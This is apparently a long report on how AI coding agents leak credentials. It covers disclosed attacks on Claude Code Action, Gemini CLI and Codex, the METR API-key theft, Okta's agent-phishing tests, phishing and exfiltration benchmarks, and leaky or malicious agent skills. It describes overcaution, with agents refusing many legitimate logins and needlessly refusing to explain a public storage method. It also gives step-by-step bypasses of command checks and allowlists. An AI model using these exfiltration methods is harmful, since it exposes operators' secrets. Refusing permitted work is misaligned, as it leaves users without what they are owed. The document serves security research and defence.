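In July 2026, Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, disclosed attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He had tested the agents in the vendors' own repositories and default configurations, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* points out that other organisations using those defaults could be exposed to the same attacks.

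Meged's Anthropic target was Claude Code Action, a more general tool than the security reviewer. When someone mentions Claude in an issue, the agent reads the discussion and edits the code. Since nobody is there to approve each command, the action has to approve some in advance. Notes on his talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe how he extracted secrets from the action three times.

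At first the action allowed certain commands for git, the program that records and uploads changes to code. Anthropic ran 23 checks on each command for signs of a second, hidden command. Meged found a legitimate git option that makes git itself start another program. A command using this option showed none of those signs, so it passed the checks, and the attacker could take every secret in the workflow.

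Anthropic removed that command and most of the others. But Claude Code had a built-in list of more than 40 commands that it treated as read-only and ran without asking. A second, shorter list confined some of them to the project folder. Commands on the first list but not the second could read any file on the runner. When Meged reported this, Anthropic replied that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to take data out.

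Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file, so an agent that can read any file can read the secrets stored in them. The GitHub action also had an option to write every tool result to the run's summary page, which published any secrets those results contained. Anthropic stopped secrets from leaking through the summary page but left the agent able to read files.

That left Meged able to read secrets but with nowhere to send them. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages normally requires permission before it contacts a new site, but not for about 98 sites that developers often consult, including Hugging Face. Anyone can publish a model there, and the site shows download counts publicly. Meged set up pages on the site and had the agent visit them so that changes in their counts revealed the secret one character at a time. The agent never contacted a server of his, and an outbound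 allowlist that permitted Hugging Face would have let the requests through.

Anthropic recorded this last flaw as CVE-2026-54316. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* lists it as present from version 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 and attributes it to an approval of the whole site, including pages that attackers controlled. The three rounds took about three months.

Meged told Help Net Security that each patch closed the hole he had reported, and that he could also see from it where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and so where to look next. He criticizes the bounties because a company that pays for each bypass separately can regard each one as settled while the weakness they share remains.

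### Gemini's advisory and Codex's shared folder

Google published its advisory on 24 April 2026, three months before Meged spoke publicly. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity at 10.0, the highest possible. The score reflects an attack that works over the network, requires no privileges or user action, and can cause damage beyond the vulnerable program.

The advisory covers two faults. Aikido, a security company, explains that Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder when it ran without a user present, so it could load settings from a repository's files before anyone had decided to trust them. The second fault was in the mode that approves all tool calls, which automated workflows use because nobody is there to approve them. Operators could supply a list of permitted commands in this mode, but Gemini CLI didn't reliably enforce it. Both faults affected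 versions up to 0.39.0, and Google fixed them in 0.39.1.

Meged exploited the unenforced list to attack Google's own repository, where an agent sorted every new issue from any GitHub user. Google had kept the secrets out of the environment of the agent's commands, but as in Copilot, the parent process still had them and a command could read them there. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a single issue was enough to obtain the secrets and permission to change a repository with more than 100,000 GitHub stars.

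Google's fix changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces Google's warning that the update might break existing workflows. Meged credits Google for titling its notice an update to the trust model, because that described the issue as a design problem.

In OpenAI's case, a workflow in its repository ran Codex twice in one job, on the same copy of the code. In the first run, Codex read an issue, which anyone could have written, and classified it. An ordinary program checked the classification. Codex then ran again to label the issue, this time with a GitHub token.

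The designers plainly expected hostile text, since they kept the token away from the run that read it. But Codex loads AGENTS.md from the project folder as instructions each time it starts, and Meged got the first run to write that file. The first run's classification was correct and passed its check, and the second run then loaded the attacker's file as its instructions. The notes describe the first run as having no tools, so it is hard to see how it wrote a file. Presumably the sandbox still permitted changes to the folder, because OpenAI's fix included making it read-only. OpenAI also split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the code and added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects. Agents can pass hostile text to one another through other kinds of shared storage as well as through a project folder.

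### Does the fault lie in the harness?

Meged argues that prompt injection was only the means of delivery in all these attacks. He told Help Net Security that the vulnerabilities were in how the harness decided what to trust and how those decisions combined. One part of the harness approves a command because it is read-only, and another publishes the output by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he says, but together they leak a secret.

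Meged's second attack on Anthropic fits this exactly, since an agent that reads files and posts a public summary can leak secrets only if it can do both. The Codex workflow also fits, as does Guan's attack on Copilot, which Meged had no part in. Letting a coding agent upload to GitHub makes sense as long as the agent can't access the secrets.

Other cases are simpler than Meged suggests. A check that approves a git command without detecting that the command starts another program is faulty on its own, as is a list of permitted commands that the software doesn't enforce. Claude Code Security Review put the title into the prompt and left the tools unrestricted, so its design involved hardly any decisions that could have combined badly. These faults are in the harness, as he says, but a programmer could have found each by examining one component.

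Better support for his view comes from a flaw that required no prompt injection, so even a model that never followed a hostile instruction would not have prevented the attack. *TRA-2026-27*, from the security company Tenable, describes how Claude Code Action, when someone called it on a pull request, downloaded the contributor's version of the project and accepted the settings in it. Those settings could name an MCP server, a program that the action then started without asking. This let an outsider's program run on the runner with access to all the workflow's secrets. Tenable reported the flaw in February 2026, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.78.

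A more resistant model reduces the risk from attacks that go through the model. The Decoder reports that on Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8, compared with 2.0% against Opus 5. Even after an operator switches to Opus 5, strangers can still keep filing issues until one works.

Meged proposes that the harness check again whenever it uses something, instead of relying on a label from an earlier stage. For example, it would re-check a command labelled read-only before putting the command's output on a public page. This is sound, but the second check can also fail. Copilot's secret scanner checked outgoing data, and a standard encoding got past it. OpenAI separated the two jobs, so the run that reads the stranger's text can no longer leave files for the run that has the token. This seems the stronger fix, because it doesn't depend on recognising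 a secret or an attack.

### Who should keep hostile text out

In its response to Guan, Anthropic places much of the responsibility on the operator. Its documentation recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before an outside contributor's pull request can start any workflow. Claude Code Action has a similar rule built in. By default, only users with write access to the repository can trigger it, according to GMO Flatt Security.

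There is a good case for this, because only a project's maintainers know whether they need an agent to read strangers' contributions, and only they can decide which secrets to put on the runner. If a maintainer had read Guan's pull request title before the security review started, the attack would probably have failed. Guan himself asks operators to give an agent only what its task requires. An agent that summarises issues, for instance, doesn't need a token that can change the repository.

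An operator could follow the advice and still be exposed. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that the check for write access accepted any account that GitHub marked as a bot. He wrote an issue that looked like an error message with recovery steps. Claude followed the steps, read its own environment variables and posted their values to the issue, as The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* recounts. Meged's demonstration is weaker evidence on this point because the notes on his talk don't explain how an outsider's request got past the write-access check.

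A maintainer can also approve a run without having seen all the text the agent will read. Claude Code Action ignores text added after a maintainer authorises a run, so that an attacker can't change the request. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reports that the action could take the cut-off time from a less privileged user's event instead, which let text the maintainer had never seen into a run with the maintainer's authority. Anthropic accepted the flaw and rated its severity high, at 7.5. In the Copilot attack, the maintainer looked at the issue before assigning it, but GitHub's page didn't display the malicious part.

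Some operators were careless, but Anthropic contributed to the problem. Its example workflow for sorting issues contained a setting that let anyone trigger the action. Anthropic's documentation described the setting as risky, but, according to The Next Web, many repositories copied it along with the example. People generally assume that a vendor's example is safe to use, and a warning on another page does little to correct them.

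The argument about untrusted input is very weak in Google's case, because Meged used the configuration that Google's documentation recommended for workflows that process such input. Google's own workflow was meant to sort issues from the public, so its operator could not accept only trusted text and still use the product. The operator had restricted the agent's commands, as Guan and others advise, but the software failed to apply the restriction.

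ThreatCluster's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* reproduces a press commentary that accuses vendors of dismissing flaws in AI as "expected behavior". The commentary also allows, fairly, that vendors may be unable to fix prompt injection. But most of the flaws that Guan, Meged and the others found were failures of conventional software, and the vendors repaired many of them once someone showed them a theft. It seems reasonable to hold operators responsible for the secrets and permissions they grant, and vendors for making the restrictions work and shipping safe defaults. Vendors also have to tell users when a restriction has failed, which none of them did after Comment and Control.

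Anthropic noted that attackers had exploited variants of the flaws RyotaK reported before he published his findings, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* describes a case from February 2026, drawing on press coverage of RyotaK's work. Attackers compromised a Claude Code Action workflow belonging to Cline, another coding agent, and stole the token the project used to publish releases on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. They then published a version of Cline that contained an unauthorised agent and stayed available for about eight hours.

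## Agents asked for a key: the METR theft and tests of models

In March 2026 a thief took an API key from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, by reaching a researcher's agent directly and asking it for the key. The attackers in the GitHub cases had to hide their instructions in an issue, a title or a file, because the agents were working for someone else.

### How the thief got METR's key

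METR (2026) described the theft in a security report on 31 August. A researcher was running agents on a personal EC2 instance, a virtual machine rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard for these agents on the public internet, behind a Google login. The machine held an API key for the account METR uses to access publicly available models.

The dashboard was vibe-coded, meaning that an AI wrote it from plain-language descriptions. Its login check failed open, so a fault in the check let everyone in. The program gave no warning, and for several days anyone on the internet could use the dashboard.

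METR suspects that the attacker was searching for sites like this one. A website needs a certificate for encrypted connections, and public logs list new certificates with the sites' names. An attacker can search these logs for names that suggest language models or agents. Some of those sites will be hastily built and use a model provider's key.

The attacker prompted an agent to reveal its provider key, and the agent did. They also added an SSH key to the machine, which let them log in remotely even if the researcher repaired the dashboard. Over three weeks they used the stolen credentials to consume model credits with a commercial value of about $600,000. METR didn't lose that money, because the model developer had given it the credits for free.

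All three conditions for theft were met without indirect injection. The agent could read the key, the attacker could steer the agent by typing to it, and the agent's reply gave the attacker the key. An agent that ignored every hostile web page might still have revealed the key, because the attacker was the user.

METR doesn't give the attacker's wording or name the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent objected at first. A refusal might not have helped much, because the attacker added a login key to the machine, and someone who can log in can usually look for the API key without the agent's help.

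The stolen key's narrow permissions limited the damage. METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity, and this key was in the second, which includes keys for models that anyone can pay to use. Keys for unreleased models, or for models without their usual safeguards, are in the third level, and this researcher had no access to them. METR believes the attacker obtained no sensitive information.

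### Why nobody noticed for three weeks

METR's evaluations often use very large numbers of tokens, so heavy use of the account didn't look suspicious. A thief using a stolen key shares its rate limit (the cap on how many requests the provider will accept in a given time) with the owner, so the owner should see more rejected requests. But METR's staff were used to rate-limit errors, because they often test models before release, which produces many odd ones unrelated to heavy use. METR's usage dashboard also didn't show every user the data on rejected requests.

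Because its credits were free, METR also received no large bill that could eventually have alerted it to the theft. It had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

Checking the bill is also a slow way to notice a stolen key. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. In February someone used their Google key to run up $82,314 in two days, a faster rate than in METR's case. The developers denied knowingly exposing the key, and Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their credentials. One developer argued that a provider should stop charges automatically when they jump this far. That seems right, since only the provider can see the requests as they arrive and refuse them.

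Once METR's staff realised that the extra usage wasn't part of an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine. They stopped the machine, kept a copy of it to examine and replaced every credential it held. They also revoked the researcher's access and wiped the researcher's laptop. Replacing only the API key would not have been enough, because the attacker could have logged in with the SSH key and copied the new API key.

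METR then clarified its rules on putting its credentials on machines it doesn't own, and it now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to make public. It also expanded its monitoring, reduced false alarms, shortened the lifetime of credentials and added spending alerts to keys where the provider allows them. An alert is weaker than a hard limit because it only helps if someone acts on it. But none of these measures depends on a model refusing to reveal a key.

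Such thefts are likely to continue, because stolen model keys have buyers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports on the security company Bitsight's study of 16 criminal forums from February to August. One seller there offers MONST3R-AI, a tool that searches other people's systems for weaknesses. The buyer pastes in stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets. The keys' owners pay for the attacks. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight couldn't verify.

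METR doesn't know, or hasn't disclosed, what the thief used the models for. In May, other attackers used many agents to probe METR's public systems. They apparently wanted money, and perhaps access to the most capable models. METR found no sign that they got in.

### A token in a screenshot

*Phishing the agent* (2026), by Kirk and Daly of Okta, a company that sells login and identity management, describes tests of how well a model's caution protects a credential when the attacker can talk to the agent. The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control from their phones through messaging apps such as Telegram. In the main test, OpenClaw ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to a Mac, including Keychain, where Apple's computers store passwords and tokens. The researchers played an attacker who had taken over the owner's Telegram account. As in the METR theft, the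 attacker's messages appeared to the agent to come from its user.

The attacker wanted an OAuth refresh token, which a program can exchange, usually many times, for temporary access to an account. They asked the agent to retrieve the token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be a security risk. The agent praised the precaution and agreed to show the token on the Mac instead, in a terminal window that the attacker couldn't see from Telegram.

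The researchers still had to get the token into the chat, which models usually resist. They reset the agent, which cleared its context window. The agent had been running only a short time and had saved nothing to its memory, so it had no record of displaying the token. They then asked it for a screenshot of the desktop, and it posted one in the chat with the token visible.

Taking a screenshot for the computer's owner is an ordinary request, and it was dangerous here only because of what the agent had done before the reset. Kirk and Daly found that Claude models often noticed repeated attempts to cross a line and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. But that caution came from the conversation in the context window, which anyone who controls the agent can clear. A warning in the agent's memory files wouldn't solve this, since the attacker in this scenario could edit or delete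 those files.

Refusals did slow the attack. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk said that an attacker has to work "long and slow" to trick an agent. That may deter someone trying thousands of targets, but it is less of an obstacle to someone who wants one company's token and can reset the agent whenever it starts refusing.

Some other tests took far less patience. When the researchers asked for the refresh token of a test Gmail account, the agent posted it in Telegram, then correctly warned that this was unsafe and that the user should revoke the token. By then, an attacker would have had a copy. In another test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a helpdesk administrator. It could retrieve a Wi-Fi password from Keychain because the Mac's user had earlier chosen "always allow" for certain items, and it sent the password to the attacker.

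The worst result came from dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model whose makers leave out the usual safety restrictions. The researchers asked it to complete an enquiry form on a fictional pie company's website. In the email address field, it entered everything in its credential store, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token. Neither the user's instructions nor the website included a request for them.

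Models also refused requests when they had no reason to. One agent became suspicious and refused to explain how a session token was stored, then changed its answer when the researchers pointed out that the storage method was public. Such reversals make it hard to predict what an agent will protect.

These single demonstrations come from a company that sells products for controlling what agents can access. They show that the attacks can work, but the company gives no success rates. Kirk and Daly conclude that an agent can't expose a secret it never received, which is also the reasoning behind designs that leave the key with a separate program.

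### Refusals that contain the secret

The agent that posted the Gmail token and then apologised was not an isolated case. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) placed protected values in the context of models in nine configurations and made requests designed to extract them. The final answer contained a protected value in 52 of 895 trials, and in 27 of those 52 the model quoted the value while refusing the request.

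A test that counts refusals would score those 27 answers as successes, and a developer who reads only the first line of a reply might do the same. The leaks were concentrated in a few configurations, and three of the nine never leaked, so the overall rate of about 6% doesn't describe any particular model. Lee and Lee also point out that every trial began with the value already in the context window. A clean answer therefore showed only that the model hadn't repeated the value.

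A model can also recognise a fact as private and then reveal it through its actions. *AgentTell* (2026) studied web-browsing agents that had learned something private about their user, such as their subscription plan. In 1,383 sessions, the agent noted in its memory that it wouldn't share the fact, but it leaked it in 784 of them (57%). In one of these, Claude noted that it was proceeding without sharing the user's plan with a new site, then opened that site's guide to the plan. A website can see which pages a visitor opens, so the click revealed the plan.

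The private facts in *AgentTell* were not credentials. A password contains far more information than the name of a plan, so one click can't reveal it. Elad Meged's attack on Claude Code Action did extract a secret through page visits, but it needed a series of visits designed for the purpose. The lesson from *AgentTell* that applies to credentials is that an agent's stated intention to protect something is poor evidence that it will.

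### Passwords on the wrong site

In phishing, an attacker imitates a trusted service to get someone to enter a password. If an agent mistakes a phishing page for the real one, entering the password looks like part of its task, so the page doesn't have to tell the agent to ignore its instructions.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this. The researchers built login pages for 15 invented services, including banks, shops and health providers, in a local simulator with made-up credentials. The agents could open pages and submit forms, and reply to email in the tests that included an inbox. The researchers counted only what the agents submitted, not what they claimed to have done.

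In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to log in to a named service. In the autonomous setting, the agent holds the details of all the user's accounts and has to sort an inbox. One of the emails asks for action on an account, but the user never requests a login. Half of the 512 directed and 256 autonomous scenarios are phishing. Each phishing scenario is paired with a legitimate one that involves the same service and kind of request but uses the genuine address.

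The leak rate is the share of phishing runs in which the agent submitted any of the user's account information. The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate runs in which the agent submitted no form, whatever the reason. The table gives averages over three runs of each scenario.

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
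| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Llama's last three figures are averages of its rates under the four ways in which the researchers worded the request.

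Every model leaked credentials in both settings, and the two small open-weight models leaked most. Every model leaked less in the autonomous setting than in the directed one, but false refusals rose. Opus 4.8 leaked in 31.2% of directed phishing runs and 1.8% of autonomous ones, while its false refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. The two settings used different tasks, with no defence added between them, and Opus rarely tried to log in to any site, genuine or fake, when nobody had asked it to.

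Ahmed and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of phishing runs without a leak and the share of legitimate runs with a submission. Opus 4.8's score fell from 81.1% to 54.9%. An agent that never submitted anything would never leak and always refuse, but would score 50%. Most of the apparent improvement in security therefore came from the agent rarely submitting anything.

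Still, "false refusal" is a harsh name for some of this behaviour. Someone who asks an assistant to sort their email may not want it to log in to their bank, even if the bank's message is genuine. In a related set of 768 phishing scenarios, Opus 4.8 referred the matter to the user 722 times. Many people would prefer that when a credential can empty an account. But the user then has to do the work and decide whether the link is safe, and phishing works by getting people to make that decision wrongly.

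### What the models missed

The phishing scenarios used eight kinds of clue, such as a misspelled address, a bare IP address or a certificate warning. A large part of the leaks came from pages with the correct host name but an unencrypted connection. In the directed setting, Opus 4.8 submitted credentials in 90.6% of these cases, compared with 9.4% for misspelled addresses. The other models did about as badly on unencrypted pages.

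An unencrypted login is unsafe because anyone who controls part of the network between the agent and the site can read the password or imitate the site. It is different from sending a password to a stranger's domain, but the benchmark counts both as leaks. Each clue appeared equally often. Without the unencrypted pages, the directed leak rate would fall from 31.2% to about 23% for Opus 4.8 and from 19.9% to about 10% for Sonnet 5, which is still high for an assistant with a bank password.

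The researchers also tried several forms of guidance. General advice to act safely did little, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more often with it in the directed setting (53.6%, against 46.9% with no advice). When the user asked the agent to check the link first, agents leaked less often but also completed fewer legitimate tasks. For GPT-5-mini, this wording cut leaks from 59.9% to 9.4% but raised false refusals from none to 46.9%. In the autonomous setting, the five closed models completed at most 4.2% of legitimate tasks when given cautious wording.

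Giving the agent the service's official domain and telling it to compare that with the site's domain worked much better. In the directed setting, Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 46.9% to 12.0%, and its false refusal rate fell from 18.8% to zero. GPT-5-mini also improved on both measures, so the trade-off between security and usefulness isn't inevitable. The models had been guessing which sites were genuine, and more caution changed how often they took that risk, but the official domain let them check.

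Even with a tool that checked the address for them, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each leaked credentials in 12.5% of phishing runs. Exactly the same share of scenarios had the right host but no encryption. Ahmed and colleagues report that such pages pass a comparison of host names, so these were probably the cases that got through. Ordinary software could enforce both rules without relying on the model, by refusing to fill in a password unless the host matches and the connection is encrypted.

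Agents that submitted a login to a fake site also tended to complete a second "verification" page, which took identity and financial details.

Agents that avoided the false site often failed to go on and finish the user's task. In a further test, the user had a real matter to settle, such as an unpaid bill, and the agent could find the genuine address in the account records or an earlier email. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached the genuine site without leaking anything in 27.7% of the 672 cases where this was possible, and it leaked in 10.4%. Opus 4.8 never leaked, but it didn't reach the genuine site in any case.

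Restricting where an agent may send a password protects against phishing, because a false address can be compared with the real one. It would not have helped METR, because the thief asked for the key in the agent's own dashboard. There was no false address to detect, and the request appeared to come from the user.

### Secrets sent during a summary

A model can refuse only if it notices that someone is asking for something it shouldn't give. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which the user asks only for a summary and sees only a summary. Many assistants fetch a preview of any link that appears in a conversation, including the page's title and metadata (the descriptions that websites provide for search engines and chat apps). The harness adds this text to the context window, although the user may never see it. The preview was how hostile instructions reached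 the model in this test, whereas in the attack on Devin it was a possible way for data to leave.

The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model that they ran locally. They put a secret in its context window, gave it a tool for making web requests, and asked it to summarise a page containing an instruction to send the secret to a server. They placed this instruction in the page's title, metadata, body or link text. They also varied whether the page loaded directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They tested each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

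The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of these successful attacks, its final answer contained nothing suspicious, so a person or program that checked only the answer would have missed the theft. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with harmless pages.

When the page loaded directly and requested the whole secret at once, the attack worked every time from the title, body or link text, and in 96.7% of runs from the metadata. Splitting the secret across several requests is meant to defeat filters that look for a whole key in one request. It made the attack less reliable because the model had to keep track of the pieces, but 60% to 90% of those runs still reached the server, depending on the set-up. Lan and colleagues report that the share of runs with sensitive data in the first request fell from 96.7% to 26.3% with splitting. But they give only 15.8%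 for the first three requests together. That figure can't be lower than the one for the first request alone, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The researchers acknowledge that the test favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the model's context, the system prompt was minimal, and nothing cleaned the page before it reached the context window. Because the user had also asked for the page, the attacks through its body were ordinary indirect injection. The attacks through the title and metadata are better evidence about attacks through previews.

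Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. The later results for Opus 5 are evidence against this, though the change is recent. VentureBeat reports that in earlier tests of Anthropic's browser agent, an attacker who adapted to its behaviour succeeded in 31.5% of attempts before safeguards were added. An 88% success rate against a small model from an older generation is therefore weak evidence about Opus 5, but it matters to anyone who runs a small open model to save money or keep data in-house.

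### Which defences stopped the requests

The same researchers tested each defence 30 times against one version of the attack, in which the instruction was in the body of a page that loaded directly.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send the secret | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
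| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Checks for suspicious addresses and redirects | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The warning told the model never to follow instructions from web content, but the model still followed them in 20 of 30 runs. The tags alone made no difference. Adding them to the warning lowered the number of successful attacks to 17 of 30, a drop that could easily be chance.

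The allowlist is the most convincing of the successful defences, because the agent tried to send the secret in every run and the harness blocked every attempt. An allowlist checks only the destination, so it makes no difference whether the secret is sent whole or in pieces. The checks for suspicious addresses also did well, but they searched for words that the test server's address happened to contain, and a real attacker would choose a less obvious address.

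The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. A filter inspects a request after the model has written it, so it can't have caused the model to write fewer requests unless the model somehow learned of the filter. The model made no attempts when the filter for random-looking strings was in place, so the test didn't show whether that filter could block one. The researchers suggest that the model avoided such strings because of the monitoring, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

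The attacker's domain in these runs was clearly outside the allowlist. Lan and colleagues warn that real attackers can go through a compromised trusted site or one that redirects visitors elsewhere. The attacks through GitHub and Hugging Face didn't need a compromised site, because anyone could post or download there. An allowlist is most useful for an agent that needs few destinations. A summariser, for example, may not need to send data anywhere.

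The researchers doubt that asking the user to approve every web request would work. A user who wants a summary can't easily judge a request described as a connection check, and constant questions would remove much of the reason for having an agent. They propose instead that the harness track where text came from. It would mark everything from a web page as untrusted, along with any tool call the page influenced. If a marked call would send data over the network, the harness could block it or ask the user about that call alone. The researchers haven't built this. The main difficulty is deciding which text influenced a call, because the model reads all the text as one sequence.

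## Agent skills that print secrets into the model's context

In the attacks described so far, someone had to get the agent to look up a secret. An agent skill can put a secret in the context window before any attacker is involved. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability, such as filling in PDF forms. Users often download skills that strangers wrote.

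### What happens when an agent uses a skill

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, explains in plain language what the skill does and how to use it. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes how Claude loads a skill in stages. At the start of a session, the context window contains only each skill's name and description. When a user's request matches a description, Claude reads the rest of SKILL.md. If the instructions mention a script, Claude runs it with a shell command and receives only what the script prints. This saves space in the context window, but it means the model normally runs the code without having read it.

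Many harnesses run skills on the user's computer with the agent's privileges, so a script can read the same environment variables and configuration files as the agent. Anthropic gives skills no network access when they run through its API, but in Claude Code they have the same network access as any other program on the computer. Anthropic advises people to treat a skill like installed software, and to use only skills that they wrote themselves or got from Anthropic. Few people who browse public marketplaces are probably following that advice. The largest open-source marketplace, SkillsMP, offers more than 1.6 million skills, according to Wake Forest University's *AI agents are all the rage—but research shows they leak private data*.

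### From a debugging line to the context window

A program can print text to standard output, which is meant for results, or to standard error, which is meant for warnings and other diagnostics. When a developer runs a script in a terminal, both normally appear on the developer's own screen. It is therefore fairly harmless for the developer to print a token to see why a service rejects it, but they can easily forget to remove that line before publishing the script.

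When an agent runs the script, the harness captures the printed text and adds it to the context window, as it does with any tool output. Agent Skills' guide for skill authors, *using scripts*, explains that agents read both standard output and standard error to decide what to do next. Moving the debugging line to standard error therefore doesn't keep the token from the model.

Suppose a developer writes a skill that books meeting rooms. Its script reads the user's calendar token from an environment variable. During testing the calendar service rejects the token, so the developer adds a line that prints it, spots a missing character, and publishes the skill without removing the line. An office manager later installs the skill and asks for a room. The script prints the manager's token and books the room. The harness adds the output to the context window and sends it to the model's provider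 with the next request. The agent reports that the room is booked, and the manager sees nothing wrong.

The manager then asks the agent to answer the replies to the invitation. One reply, from an outsider, contains hidden instructions to include the earlier booking output in the answer. If the agent obeys, the outsider receives a working token. The token is already in the agent's context, so a rule against reading environment variables at that point would not prevent the leak.

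Chen and colleagues found that a real skill, google-workspace, printed both an access token and a refresh token. They confirmed in a sandbox that indirect prompt injection could extract the tokens.

### How the researchers tested 17,022 skills

That case comes from their April 2026 study, the first large one on how skills leak credentials. They took a snapshot of SkillsMP on 12 February, when it held 170,226 skills, and randomly sampled a tenth of them. They set aside 8,343 of these 17,022 skills because a keyword search found no mention of credentials in them.

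They filtered the other skills' instructions and code separately. In the instructions, they looked for a credential term close to a verb such as "send" or "log", and for phrases typical of prompt injection or social engineering. In the code, they checked whether a credential went into a function that prints text, writes a file or contacts the network. This left 3,156 skills.

The researchers ran each of these skills in an isolated container, with Claude Code as the agent and fake credentials that carried a marker unique to the skill. Three runs used an ordinary request, and in three hostile runs the skill processed outside content with a hidden instruction to reveal the key. A skill remained under suspicion if signs of a leak appeared in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run, as they did for 1,427 skills.

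Three reviewers then compared what each skill did with what its documentation declared. They cleared 907 skills that had a declared and necessary reason to transmit a credential, such as a calendar skill that has to send a token to the calendar service. The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 separate issues.

### Ten patterns of leakage

The reviewers judged 437 of the 520 skills careless and 83 malicious. They sorted the issues into four patterns for careless skills and six for malicious ones.

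| Kind of skill | Pattern | What the skill does | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Information exposure | Prints a secret in logs, debugging output or responses | 1,007 |
| Careless | Hard-coded credentials | Contains a secret in its code, documentation or settings | 249 |
| Careless | Insecure storage | Passes a secret in a command's arguments or a web address | 110 |
| Careless | Artifact leakage | Leaves a secret in temporary files, caches or command history | 5 |
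| Malicious | Remote exploitation | Gives the attacker remote control of the machine | 176 |
| Malicious | Defence evasion | Encodes its commands to hide them from scanners | 116 |
| Malicious | Credential compromise | Tricks the user out of a password, or takes keys from the machine | 28 |
| Malicious | Data exfiltration | Records keystrokes or sends data to the attacker | 12 |
| Malicious | Resource hijacking | Mines cryptocurrency | 4 |
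| Malicious | Persistence | Keeps the attacker's access open | 1 |

Information exposure, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to debug logging, makes up 73.5% of the issues in careless skills and 59% of all 1,708 issues. The lower half of the table is better read as a list of what malicious skills do once installed, because some of the malicious patterns, such as mining cryptocurrency, aren't credential leaks.

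Artifact leakage is rare but can be serious. One skill for packaging Mac software wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that every program on the computer could normally read. Anyone who copied the key could have signed software in the developer's name.

About 72% of the skills with hard-coded credentials had commit messages that mentioned an AI assistant such as Copilot or Claude. The researchers suggest that coding assistants may be spreading the practice of hard-coding credentials. This is plausible, since NoxKey saw agents write live keys into code. But the researchers don't report how many of the other skills were also written with AI, and if most were, the 72% figure would be unremarkable.

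### Why the text and the code have to be read together

Chen and colleagues report that 397 of the 520 leaks (76.3%) came from instructions and code together, 107 from code alone and 16 from instructions alone. In a combined case, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function that forwards it to an undocumented address. The instructions look routine, and the function could be legitimate if the skill's documentation listed the address.

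A skill called weather-data-fetcher shows the same problem. It was described as a tool for fetching weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker. Reading a credential file isn't suspicious in a backup tool, so a reviewer has to know that this skill is supposed to fetch forecasts to see that it has no reason to read the file.

The researchers define a leak as exposure that a skill neither declares nor needs, so a reviewer usually can't identify one without reading the skill's description. Scanning the code is still useful because it can find many of the places where a skill passes on a secret. Only 111 of the 3,156 candidates had been flagged in both their text and their code, so at least 286 of the 397 combined cases were first flagged in only one of the two.

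### Careless skills and malicious ones

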